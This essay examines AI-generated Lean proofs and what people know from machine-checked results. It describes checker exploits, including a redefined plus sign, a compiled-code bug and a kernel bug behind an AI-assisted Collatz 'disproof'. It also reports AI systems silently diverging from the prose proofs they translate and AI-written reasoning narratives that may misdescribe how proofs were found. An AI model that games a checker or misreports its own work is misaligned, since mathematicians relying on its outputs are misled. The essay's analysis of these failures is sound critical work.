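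Mathematicians learned almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's formal proof, which closely follows the existing one. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was correct. The achievement was showing that AI could formalize thousands of pages of mathematics. Formal checking adds much more when nobody has followed the original argument.

Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling by November because Lean had changed. Nothing was wrong with the mathematics, and small repairs fixed both files without changing any theorem. Anyone who reports that Lean accepts a proof should therefore state which version they used.

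### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

Code can compile and display the right statement but prove something else. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, does this in two lines. The first redefines the plus sign for natural numbers to mean multiplication. The second proves "1 + 0 = 0", which now means 1 × 0 = 0 and is therefore true. The kernel checks the proof correctly, and Lean's list of axioms shows nothing unusual. Anyone who looks up the theorem sees only "1 + 0 = 0". The trick is obvious in a few lines, but an author could hide the redefinition among thousands of lines.

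Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises people to choose their checks according to whether the proof comes from themselves, someone they trust, or someone trying to trick them. The reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. A search that keeps trying until Lean accepts something can find a loophole even if the AI isn't looking for one or trying to deceive anyone.

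For such proofs, Lean has a tool called comparator. The user supplies a short file that contains only the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs. Lean's manual describes the procedure:

1. Comparator compiles the untrusted proof inside a sandbox and exports the proof term.
2. Outside the sandbox, where the untrusted code can't interfere, it runs the exported term through the kernel.
3. It compares the proved statement with the one in the user's file and checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

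Rute's trick fails this test because the plus sign in the user's file still means addition. Buzzard ran comparator on Anthropic's Fermat proof, and the proof passed. Comparator reduces how much a person must read, but someone still has to check that the user's file is right.

The restriction on axioms also rules out proofs that rely on compiled code. Lean can speed up a calculation by running it as an ordinary program instead of working through it in the kernel, but then the proof depends on the program doing exactly what its definition says. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a case where it doesn't. When the program is used to extract one character at an extremely distant position in a piece of text, it returns the entire text, while Lean's definition gives an empty result. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a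 non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof that uses compiled code in this way depends on an additional axiom, so comparator rejects it under its usual settings.

### The Collatz bug

The kernel itself can be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but it contained no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it.

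de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. De Moura, Lean's creator, traces the bug to types that contain one another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary one. If the container, here the list, had a parameter that it never actually used, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary definition. The kernel then never checked what the author had put there. By putting something invalid in that place, one could get the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction, and from there disprove Collatz or anything else.

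On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. An ordinary user could not have triggered the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that turns commands into terms catches the invalid argument. The disproof bypassed that part and sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested blocking that route, but de Moura thinks this would not address the underlying problem, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject a bad definition itself, wherever the definition comes from.

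Nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had a different bug. The disproof filled that place with an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed its bug a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, and Kumar's proof passed only because the check used an older version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

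Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence that independent checkers are hardly worth having. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares them to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that breaks down at the same moment as the first. He knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

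Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. A second checker, nanoda, caught every one the AI found. This shows that a second checker can catch kernel bugs, but not how often one will stop a false theorem from being accepted, because people went looking for these bugs. The checker's independence also matters. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the bug too because its developers had copied the relevant part of the official one.

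Two kernels with unrelated bugs will rarely accept the same accidental mistake. But a search that can test its output against both kernels can look for a term that both wrongly accept, much as AlphaEvolve found the weak points of its evaluators. The best defence is to make the kernels more reliable.

By October Lean came with four additional kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has a proof of correctness written by Anthropic's Claude under close human supervision. According to this proof, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent.

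This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Con-leche could also give wrong answers if the compiler that turned it into a working program had a bug. To guard against that, the developers had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation performs the same checks. A false proof would now probably have to exploit bugs in two unrelated compilers. None of this protects against a misstated theorem, because all the kernels check the same statement.

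### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sorts them into 372 families of results, which came from about 4,000 problems that the model had attempted. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. Estimates of how much Lean covers vary because people have counted different things:

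- Xena Project counts papers. Around 45% of the 722, or about 325, came with some Lean code, even if the code covered only part of the paper.
- Leech and colleagues count complete certificates, and find them for 42% of the proofs.
- Quanta Magazine counts results, and puts the share with formal proofs at about a third.
- *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts what nobody had verified when OpenAI released it, which was about half.

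A complete formal proof may cover only a special case of a problem and leave the general question open. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

Buzzard's count of partial formalizations is more worrying for anyone who relies on the label. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, in full generality, but the theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, though an impressive one. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, and Buzzard suspects it released unfinished formalizations.

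OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for formalization, because most of the papers had no code, so a single error striking at random would have had a better than even chance of landing among them. A better argument is that an equation with the wrong sign is normally false, so Lean's kernel will reject a proof that depends on it. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

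Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November, Buzzard found that people still had not asked all four questions about many of the papers, though there was no particular reason to expect those papers to fail.

### Navier–Stokes, in prose and in Lean

A formal proof can also establish the theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours and took another 17 hours to formalize and check it. The Lean version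 has about 230,000 lines.

The Navier–Stokes problem usually means the equations without an outside force, which mathematicians expect to be much harder than the forced version. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the forced version a controversial loophole in the prize's rules. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. In November, Levent Alpöge posted an AI-assisted proof for the unforced equations, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the numerical part was still unpublished, so outsiders could not go through the whole argument.

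Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper on the forced equations with its Lean code. They accept that the formal theorem is correct, but argue that Lean did not check the paper's argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. They use a small example to show how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI system a proof of this based on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to translate the proof into Lean, the system silently replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a valid formal proof, even though the original argument is still wrong.

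An AI system that revises its translation of a prose proof until Lean accepts it will tend to depart from the prose. Lean checks whether the code proves the formal statement, and neither Lean nor the system has to compare the code with the prose. If the prose contains a real error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns a function F on a torus, a surface on which both coordinates wrap around. The argument needs another function G whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. The paper bounds G and its first m derivatives using F and its first m + 4 derivatives.

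1. Write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers of overall size |k|.
2. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the strength of each wave is at most about (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
3. Going from F to G can multiply the strength by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about (1 + |k|)^m.
4. Each wave therefore contributes at most about (1 + |k|)^−3.
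5. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r. Their total contribution is about r × r^−3 = 1/r², and these amounts have a finite sum.

The Lean version requires m + 5 derivatives of F, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−4 in the fourth step. The sum is still finite, but the bound is weaker because it requires more derivatives of F. This makes no difference to the final theorem, because the functions in the Lean code have derivatives of every order. But Lean has not checked the sharper bound in the paper.

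The second mismatch goes deeper. At one point, the argument has to show that two solutions are the same. To do this, it limits how much their difference contributes, through the pressure, near the edge of a region of radius R. Let B measure the size of the difference in that region and A how steeply it varies there, and let C be a constant. The paper's bound is

(C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

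and the one in Lean is

C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The last terms of the two bounds agree, but the first part of Lean's bound also depends on A, and there is no simple way to derive the paper's bound from Lean's. The proofs also differ. The paper uses an operator to handle the pressure and cites a published theorem about it. The Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact about the same operator, but this requires an additional derivative, which introduces the dependence on A.

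Bastounis and colleagues conclude that Lean's acceptance may offer "no confidence" in the original argument. That is right if confidence means a guarantee, but otherwise too strong, because an accepted formal proof that follows the paper closely is some evidence that the paper's strategy works, even if individual bounds differ. Using more complicated versions of the missing number m, they also prove that no AI system can always tell whether a mathematical text is well defined. This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often a good one will go wrong on real papers.

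OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. In the same month, seven formalization experts expressed a compatible view in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is correct because of the Lean code, although they find most of the prose proof incomprehensible. They add that many of the papers in the October release differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways. This leaves open whether people who accept a result on this basis know it to be true.

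Mismatches may become more common as researchers formalize their results before writing them up. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes a new use of Lean as a time-stamp, which lets researchers claim a theorem before they explain it properly. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and announced in November 2026, goes furthest in this direction. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. There is no full prose proof that could differ from the code, but anyone who wants a readable argument will have to extract it from the code.

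### One exotic sphere

OpenAI's work on four-dimensional spheres shows another way a formal result can be narrower than the papers around it. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched one-to-one in a way that is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some matching is also smooth in both directions. The function y = x³ matches the real line with itself smoothly, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at 0, so this particular matching is smooth in only one direction. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to one. To prove that a space is a counterexample, or "exotic" sphere, one has to rule out every matching that is smooth in both directions.

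In December 2026 OpenAI released six manuscripts on exotic spheres, about 465 pages in total, together with a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof needs to establish only that one exotic sphere exists, because a single counterexample refutes the conjecture. The manuscripts also say that there are infinitely many exotic spheres and calculate the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant, but the Lean theorem covers neither claim.

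The Lean proof also takes a different route from the lead manuscript, which uses Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots, to distinguish the exotic spheres from the standard one. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. The formal theorem therefore does little to support the steps of the knot argument, and it would still hold if one of those steps were wrong.

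杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that OpenAI did not run Lean or comparator when it added the files to its public collection. A separate public build did, and GeekRadar reports that Lean accepted the proof, which has no gaps and uses only the standard axioms. So the conjecture is false, whatever happens to the lead manuscript.

Kim Morrison helped develop the theory the manuscript uses, which turns Khovanov homology into a test for four-dimensional spaces. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted by the result but jokes that the argument may be nonsense, since it has no Lean proof yet. Morrison has published a plan for writing one and invited others to use their AI systems to work on it.

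## What do people know and understand when only a machine has followed the proof?

If Morrison's plan succeeds, Lean will have checked the knot argument, but possibly no person will have followed every step. Mathematicians first faced this situation in 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. Philosophers have argued ever since about what kind of knowledge such a proof gives.

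### The four-colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Some maps need all four. For example, if five regions form a ring around a sixth, the ring needs three colours, because two colours can't alternate around an odd number of regions. The region in the middle borders all five, so it needs a fourth.

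The proof starts by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and taking the smallest. It can't contain a region with only three neighbours, because we could remove that region and use four colours on the smaller map. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing region. Appel and Haken found 1,834 more complicated arrangements of regions, at least one of which would have to appear in a smallest counterexample. They then had to rule out every one, which took a supercomputer more than a month.

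*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, by Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey, describes the computer's task more simply, as confirming that four colours are enough for each of 1,834 graphs, in which points represent regions and links represent borders. This simplification makes no difference to their argument. In both versions each step is elementary, but the whole is not surveyable: no person could follow it from start to finish. Nobody has yet found a proof that people can check without a computer, although Hales lists the theorem among those that people have formalized.

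### Is running a program an experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer had turned mathematics into an empirical subject. As Duede and Davey present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has gone through all the cases, so people who believe the theorem depend on the computer's output.
2. The output supports the theorem only if carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
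3. People can't establish that by pure reasoning. They learn it from experience, as they learn that a scientific instrument is reliable.
4. Knowledge of the four-colour theorem is therefore empirical.

Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem, but denied that they know it a priori, on the strength of reasoning alone.

Tyler Burge rejected the second step in 1998 by comparing computers with memory. In the middle of a proof, a mathematician may remember proving a lemma that morning and carry on from there. The memory is a fact about the mathematician's past, but the proof doesn't include the premise "my memory is reliable". If it did, nearly all mathematical knowledge would be empirical. Burge held that memory gives the mathematician access to the earlier reasoning, and that the conclusion rests on that reasoning. People may trust their memory without testing it first, unless they have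 reason to think it has failed.

Trusting a thermometer differs from relying on memory because it involves more than reasoning. Burge classes Appel and Haken's computer with memory. Appel and Haken knew exactly what the computer was doing at each stage, for instance that it was trying to colour graph 734, and they would have done the same themselves with enough time. Duede and Davey call such a computation mathematically transparent.

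Burge is right that the proof contains no premise about computers. But somebody had to test the machine and the program before Appel and Haken could treat the machine as doing their reasoning. Duede and Davey accept this, and reply that the tests show only that the machine can do the reasoning, while the theorem rests on the reasoning itself. Tymoczko could fairly answer that the tests are the same as his second step.

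On Tymoczko's view, people need evidence that the computer is reliable before they believe a result, but on Burge's they need only lack reasons for doubt. This difference largely disappears with AI-written proofs, because people already have a reason to suspect loopholes. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty evaluators, and an AI-assisted proof got past two Lean kernels in July 2026. So even by Burge's rule, people should look for evidence that the checker works before they trust it with such a proof.

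### From a neural network to a proof checker

Burge also imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, people have good grounds to expect the next claim to be right too, but these are the same sort of grounds as for trusting a weather forecaster. Duede and Davey add that such grounds fall short of mathematical knowledge, and they apply the same standard to neural networks.

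In Duede and Davey's example, a mathematician trains a network on graphs known to be four-colourable and graphs known not to be. The network then classifies new test graphs without a mistake. Given Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs, it classifies all of them as four-colourable after about a minute. Duede and Davey hold that this gives the mathematician a strong inductive reason to believe the four-colour theorem, but not mathematical knowledge, because nobody can say what procedure the network followed.

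A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A network that misclassifies 3 graphs in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 test graphs. If its mistakes were independent, it would also have about a 42% chance of misclassifying at least one of Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs. This assumes that their graphs resemble the test graphs, which they may not.

A network with a long enough record might make fewer mistakes than a carelessly written program, but Duede and Davey's objection would still apply. They argue that the program carries out an argument people understand, so a proof exists if the program works as intended, whereas nobody knows whether the network is carrying out an argument at all.

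The network would be much more useful if it gave people something to check. If it labelled a graph as not four-colourable and a mathematician confirmed this by hand, the mathematician would know that the theorem was false. The network could also print a colouring for each of the 1,834 graphs. Each colouring would be a certificate that people could check, even though the network would be as opaque as before. For the ring of five regions with one in the middle, they would only have to compare colours across ten borders.

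Duede and Davey's main proposal extends this to proofs that nobody can read:

1. An opaque system produces a claim together with a proof, written as a series of formal steps.
2. A separate program confirms that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that each step follows by an accepted rule.
3. People understand what this program does. They could say, for example, that it is now checking whether inference 15,435 applies a particular rule correctly.
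4. If the program finds no error, people know that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the claim is true.

They conclude that people can know the claim a priori through the checker, even if nobody could ever read the proof or understand how the system found it. If the system announces that it has a proof but doesn't store one, people again have to rely on the system's track record.

### Proofs with millions of lines

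The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at about 17 million lines, is a good test of this proposal. The astrophysicist Angela Collier parodied the announcement with an imaginary AI proof: "It's 250,000 pages so you cannot check it." The blogger sunshowers (2026) objects in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that people can check such a proof, because formal systems exist to separate whether a proof is valid from whether anyone understands it.

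Collier would be right if checking a proof required a person to read it. At two minutes a page, 250,000 pages would take about four years of full-time work, and two minutes is not enough to follow a page of Lean. But if Duede and Davey are right, the length of a proof is no obstacle, because people who understand how a checker tests one step understand how it tests 17 million lines, just as someone can understand long division without having done every division problem.

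Understanding how a checker is supposed to work doesn't guarantee that it works. Lean's developers could read every line of the kernel, yet it accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. In the three days before anyone reported the bug, a person could have trusted that disproof for the same reasons as any other Lean proof, and would have been wrong. Duede and Davey's view allows for such errors, because they treat the checker's output as good grounds for belief unless something undermines it. The episode did not take away anyone's knowledge of theorems with sound proofs, just as one false memory doesn't take away everything a person knows from memory.

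Definitions are a more serious problem. The checker shows that a formal statement has a proof, and Duede and Davey's last step infers directly from this that the claim is true. This assumes that people understand the formal statement and that it matches the theorem they have in mind. An expert can confirm this for a short statement, but it is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, with its thousands of lines of definitions. Anyone who has not read these definitions, or heard from someone who has, knows only that some complicated formal statement is true. People can therefore know a theorem whose proof is far too long to read, provided that its statement and definitions are short enough for someone to read.

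The same limit applies to software. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that Claude wrote a billion lines for the proof assistant Rocq in a single verification project. Keles is optimistic about the technique but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs. A proof about a program covers only the properties that somebody wrote down.

Most people also never run the checker. Few have a machine that could compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nearly everyone who believes it compiles relies on Buzzard's word or Anthropic's.

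### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that even running the checker would not be enough. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief "basically an appeal to authority". On this view, mathematicians don't know that OpenAI's October results are true until they have studied the proofs and convinced themselves.

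The argument starts from René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could still doubt. That standard is too strict for most of life, because our senses can deceive us, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can meet it because they study abstract objects. They also learn by doubting. In an example Friedman takes from the mathematician David Bessis, someone told that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points might try to picture a line that meets it in three. The attempt fails, and the person ends up convinced and has a clearer picture of circles.

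Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when the argument leaves no alternative. Lean mechanizes part of the sceptic's role, since its kernel rejects every step that doesn't follow. A human sceptic can also ask why the theorem needs a particular assumption, or what happens in a simple case, and the prover may understand the subject better after answering.

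One reply is that mathematicians routinely rely on one another. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians use it because the community has checked it extensively, although nobody expects any one person to hold the whole proof in mind. If knowing a theorem required working through its proof oneself, most mathematicians would not know many of the theorems they cite. Even someone who works through a long proof relies, by the end, on remembering that they checked the earlier steps.

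This reply shows that Friedman's standard is too strict for knowledge, but AI-written proofs still differ from human ones in who has followed them. When a mathematician cites a colleague's theorem, somebody has normally followed each part of the argument, even if no single person has followed all of it. For much of a 17-million-line proof, there may be no such person. A kernel checks small steps more consistently than a tired referee, so this matters less for deciding whether the theorem is true than for learning whether the method would work under weaker assumptions, which the kernel doesn't check.

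Someone who doubts a Lean certificate can run it again, try a different kernel or write a new kernel, and doesn't have to settle for asking another expert. Trusting the certificate is therefore not quite an "appeal to authority", although that description does fit people who have only read the announcement.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument against formal program verification in 1979, the same year as Tymoczko. They held that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read, criticize, generalize and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution of mathematics. They argue that the social process depends on human attention, which a flood of unread proofs will use up.

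The shortage of attention is real, but DeMillo and Lipton treat the social process as the only route to justified belief, and recent events suggest that it can work with formal checking. People reduced the Collatz disproof to a short contradiction and found fatal errors in Meta's translated textbooks by reading them. They could concentrate on the checker and the statements because they didn't have to check every step of every proof. Formal checking can't do the rest of the social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe, in which mathematicians absorb a result and build on it.

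### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A proof checker can confirm this for every n by checking that 1 = 1² and n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A square of n² dots shows why it is true. Adding a row along one side, a column along an adjacent side and a dot in the corner between them takes 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number, and makes the next square. Someone who sees this can extend the idea to cubes. Covering three faces that meet at a corner of an n × n × n cube with a new layer takes 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks and makes the next cube, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³.

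Both arguments establish the first result, but the picture also suggests the second. Much of what mathematicians mean by understanding a proof is this ability to tell which ideas make it work and use them elsewhere. According to Moradifam, the geometer William Thurston emphasized that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding as well as producing formal arguments. The computer's 1,834 cases establish that four colours are enough, but they give people very little to use on other problems.

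The philosophical paper *Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further and denies that formal correctness is the goal of ordinary proofs. It holds that a formal error matters because it shows that the reasoning differs from successful mathematical reasoning. This view may explain why mathematicians value some flawed proofs, but it undervalues correctness. A mathematician who uses someone else's theorem in a longer argument needs the theorem to be true, whether or not its proof is illuminating.

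In 2026 Terence Tao repeatedly warned that AI might settle problems without giving people this kind of understanding. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he asked the audience to assume that AI will soon manage a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and then to consider what mathematicians want from their work (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

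On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, Tao (2026) used that problem as an example. Engineers and atmospheric scientists already compute fluid flows and know from experience how far to trust the results, so a proof either way would hardly change their methods. The problem was valuable mainly for what mathematicians might learn by solving it. Tao feared that a largely AI-generated solution could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

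In remarks after the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), Tao compared good open problems to a non-renewable resource that AI companies are mining. He also worried that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR two weeks after the announcement, reported that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. A reader of Fortnow's blog, Computational Complexity, linked to another of Tao's posts and commented that OpenAI had solved the problem but "did not advance the science in doing so". Another reader asked whether the same was true of Grigori Perelman, who proved the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A third answered that Perelman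 had introduced techniques for controlling Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing out a curved space, and that people had since used them on other problems.

By that test, some AI results have advanced mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. Moradifam describes how the model used algebraic number theory to construct sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0, and how mathematicians then checked and digested the argument. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers by other researchers that followed from it, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

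The first AI-written proof about matrix multiplication was also fruitful, since other researchers quickly simplified and extended it. By contrast, formalization experts found most of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper incomprehensible. These cases suggest that a machine-made proof can advance a subject if people can extract its ideas, and that the proof's form greatly affects whether they can. Tao's worry about incentives remains, because mathematicians may lose interest in a problem once it is solved, even if the proof contains good ideas.

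People can also extract the ideas from a proof long after a machine has finished it. In early 2026, two AI systems together produced a Lean proof that resolved another of Erdős's problems, number 728, and the mathematician Sothanaphan then turned it into an ordinary written argument. Moradifam suggests that the nature of understanding may change as this becomes common. Mathematicians have usually come to understand a proof by rebuilding it themselves, but they may increasingly interpret proofs they would never have built.

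Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is confident that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results, they would find many new uses for them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are willing to leave that to AI as well. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics as many people believe it has solved chess and Go. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a chess game is over once somebody wins, while mathematicians expect to use a good proof to find the next theorem.

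### Ten proofs with reconstructed histories

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with documents that might have helped people understand them. The results came from Astra, then an unreleased model. According to OpenAI, nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade, and finding the solutions cost about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also formalized each argument in Lean. The manuscript runs to 249 pages, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

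OpenAI also published what it calls "a model's narration of its thinking process" for each solution. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes this as a separate AI-written document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together". He says it is based on reasoning traces (the text that a model writes for itself as it works on a problem) that OpenAI has not released.

One of the ten results concerns games in which a referee sends a question to each of two separated players, who win if their answers fit together. Suppose their best chance of winning is 90%. If they played 100 separate games, their chance of winning all of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if they receive all 100 pairs of questions at once, they can coordinate their answers across the games and may do better. Ran Raz had proved that their chance still falls exponentially with the number of games.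 The quantum version, in which the players share entangled particles, is harder. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved only that the chance falls polynomially, for example as 1/n for n games, which would be 1 in 100 for 100 games. Astra's proof improves this to an exponential fall for all two-player quantum games.

Yuen's own paper was the starting point for the proof, which made Yuen unusually well placed to learn from the release. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumes that the proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, but adds that this "doesn't give me any understanding". Yuen thought checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but that would still not explain why anyone would try this approach, whether it belongs to a broader theory or what else it could prove. Yuen spent a frustrating hour putting these questions to ChatGPT.

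Yuen found the narration "interesting but opaque". It states the problem, jumps to the key construction and then shows by calculation that it works. The manuscript has a similar fault. After a long stretch of routine preparation, it introduces the crucial step as if it were obvious. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that Elliot Glazer made the same criticism more generally, saying that Astra is bad at recognising which parts of a proof people will find hard.

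A better narration could teach mathematicians a good deal by pointing out the decisive idea, naming the earlier results that suggested it and explaining why simpler approaches fail. They could test all of this themselves. For example, they could test the claim that a construction works because of a certain symmetry by removing the symmetry and seeing whether the proof breaks down. The lesson would be just as useful if the model had found the construction some other way. Such a narration is close to what Reichenbach called a rational reconstruction.

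The narrations cover only successes, though. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems. Someone who wants to know when a technique is worth trying would learn as much from those failures as from the successes.

The narrations are weak evidence of how the model actually found the proofs. The model wrote them afterwards, and nobody outside OpenAI has the traces to check them against. A language model can also write a plausible history for a proof that it did not find. *Lean-STaR*, for example, had GPT-4 write "retrospective thoughts" for proofs that people had written, many of them from Mathlib, and used these thoughts to train another model to reason before each step. GPT-4 had no access to what the human authors had been thinking, so its thoughts could be useful for training without accurately describing how the proofs were found.

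A theorem doesn't show how it was found, because different searches can reach it by different arguments. Within a day of the release, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Fable to solve five of the ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access. According to thezvi, Alpöge thought the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of certain convex shapes.

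OpenAI could make the narrations more credible by publishing the traces. Readers could then see whether the decisive idea appears where the narration places it, and what the model tried before that. But even a complete trace would leave out part of the search, because a model computes a great deal between one word and the next. Press reports suggest that Astra runs its signals through some of its layers repeatedly before producing each piece of text. Raschka explains that such a model may need to write down fewer intermediate steps and may do more of the work in internal states that nobody can read as text. Making an ordinary model larger has the same effect.

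## What justifies a result that only observation can test?

A mathematician can accept a theorem without knowing what happened inside the model that proved it, because the mathematician can check the proof. Predictions about the physical world don't come with a comparable proof. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outputs coordinates for a protein's atoms. Anyone can check that no two atoms overlap and that the bonds have sensible lengths, but many wrong shapes would pass these checks, so the coordinates alone can't show whether the protein has the predicted shape.

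A computed design for a new material doesn't prove that anyone can make it, just as a forecast of rain on Thursday doesn't prove that it will rain. People can test a particular prediction by experiment or observation, or they can rely on the system that made it.

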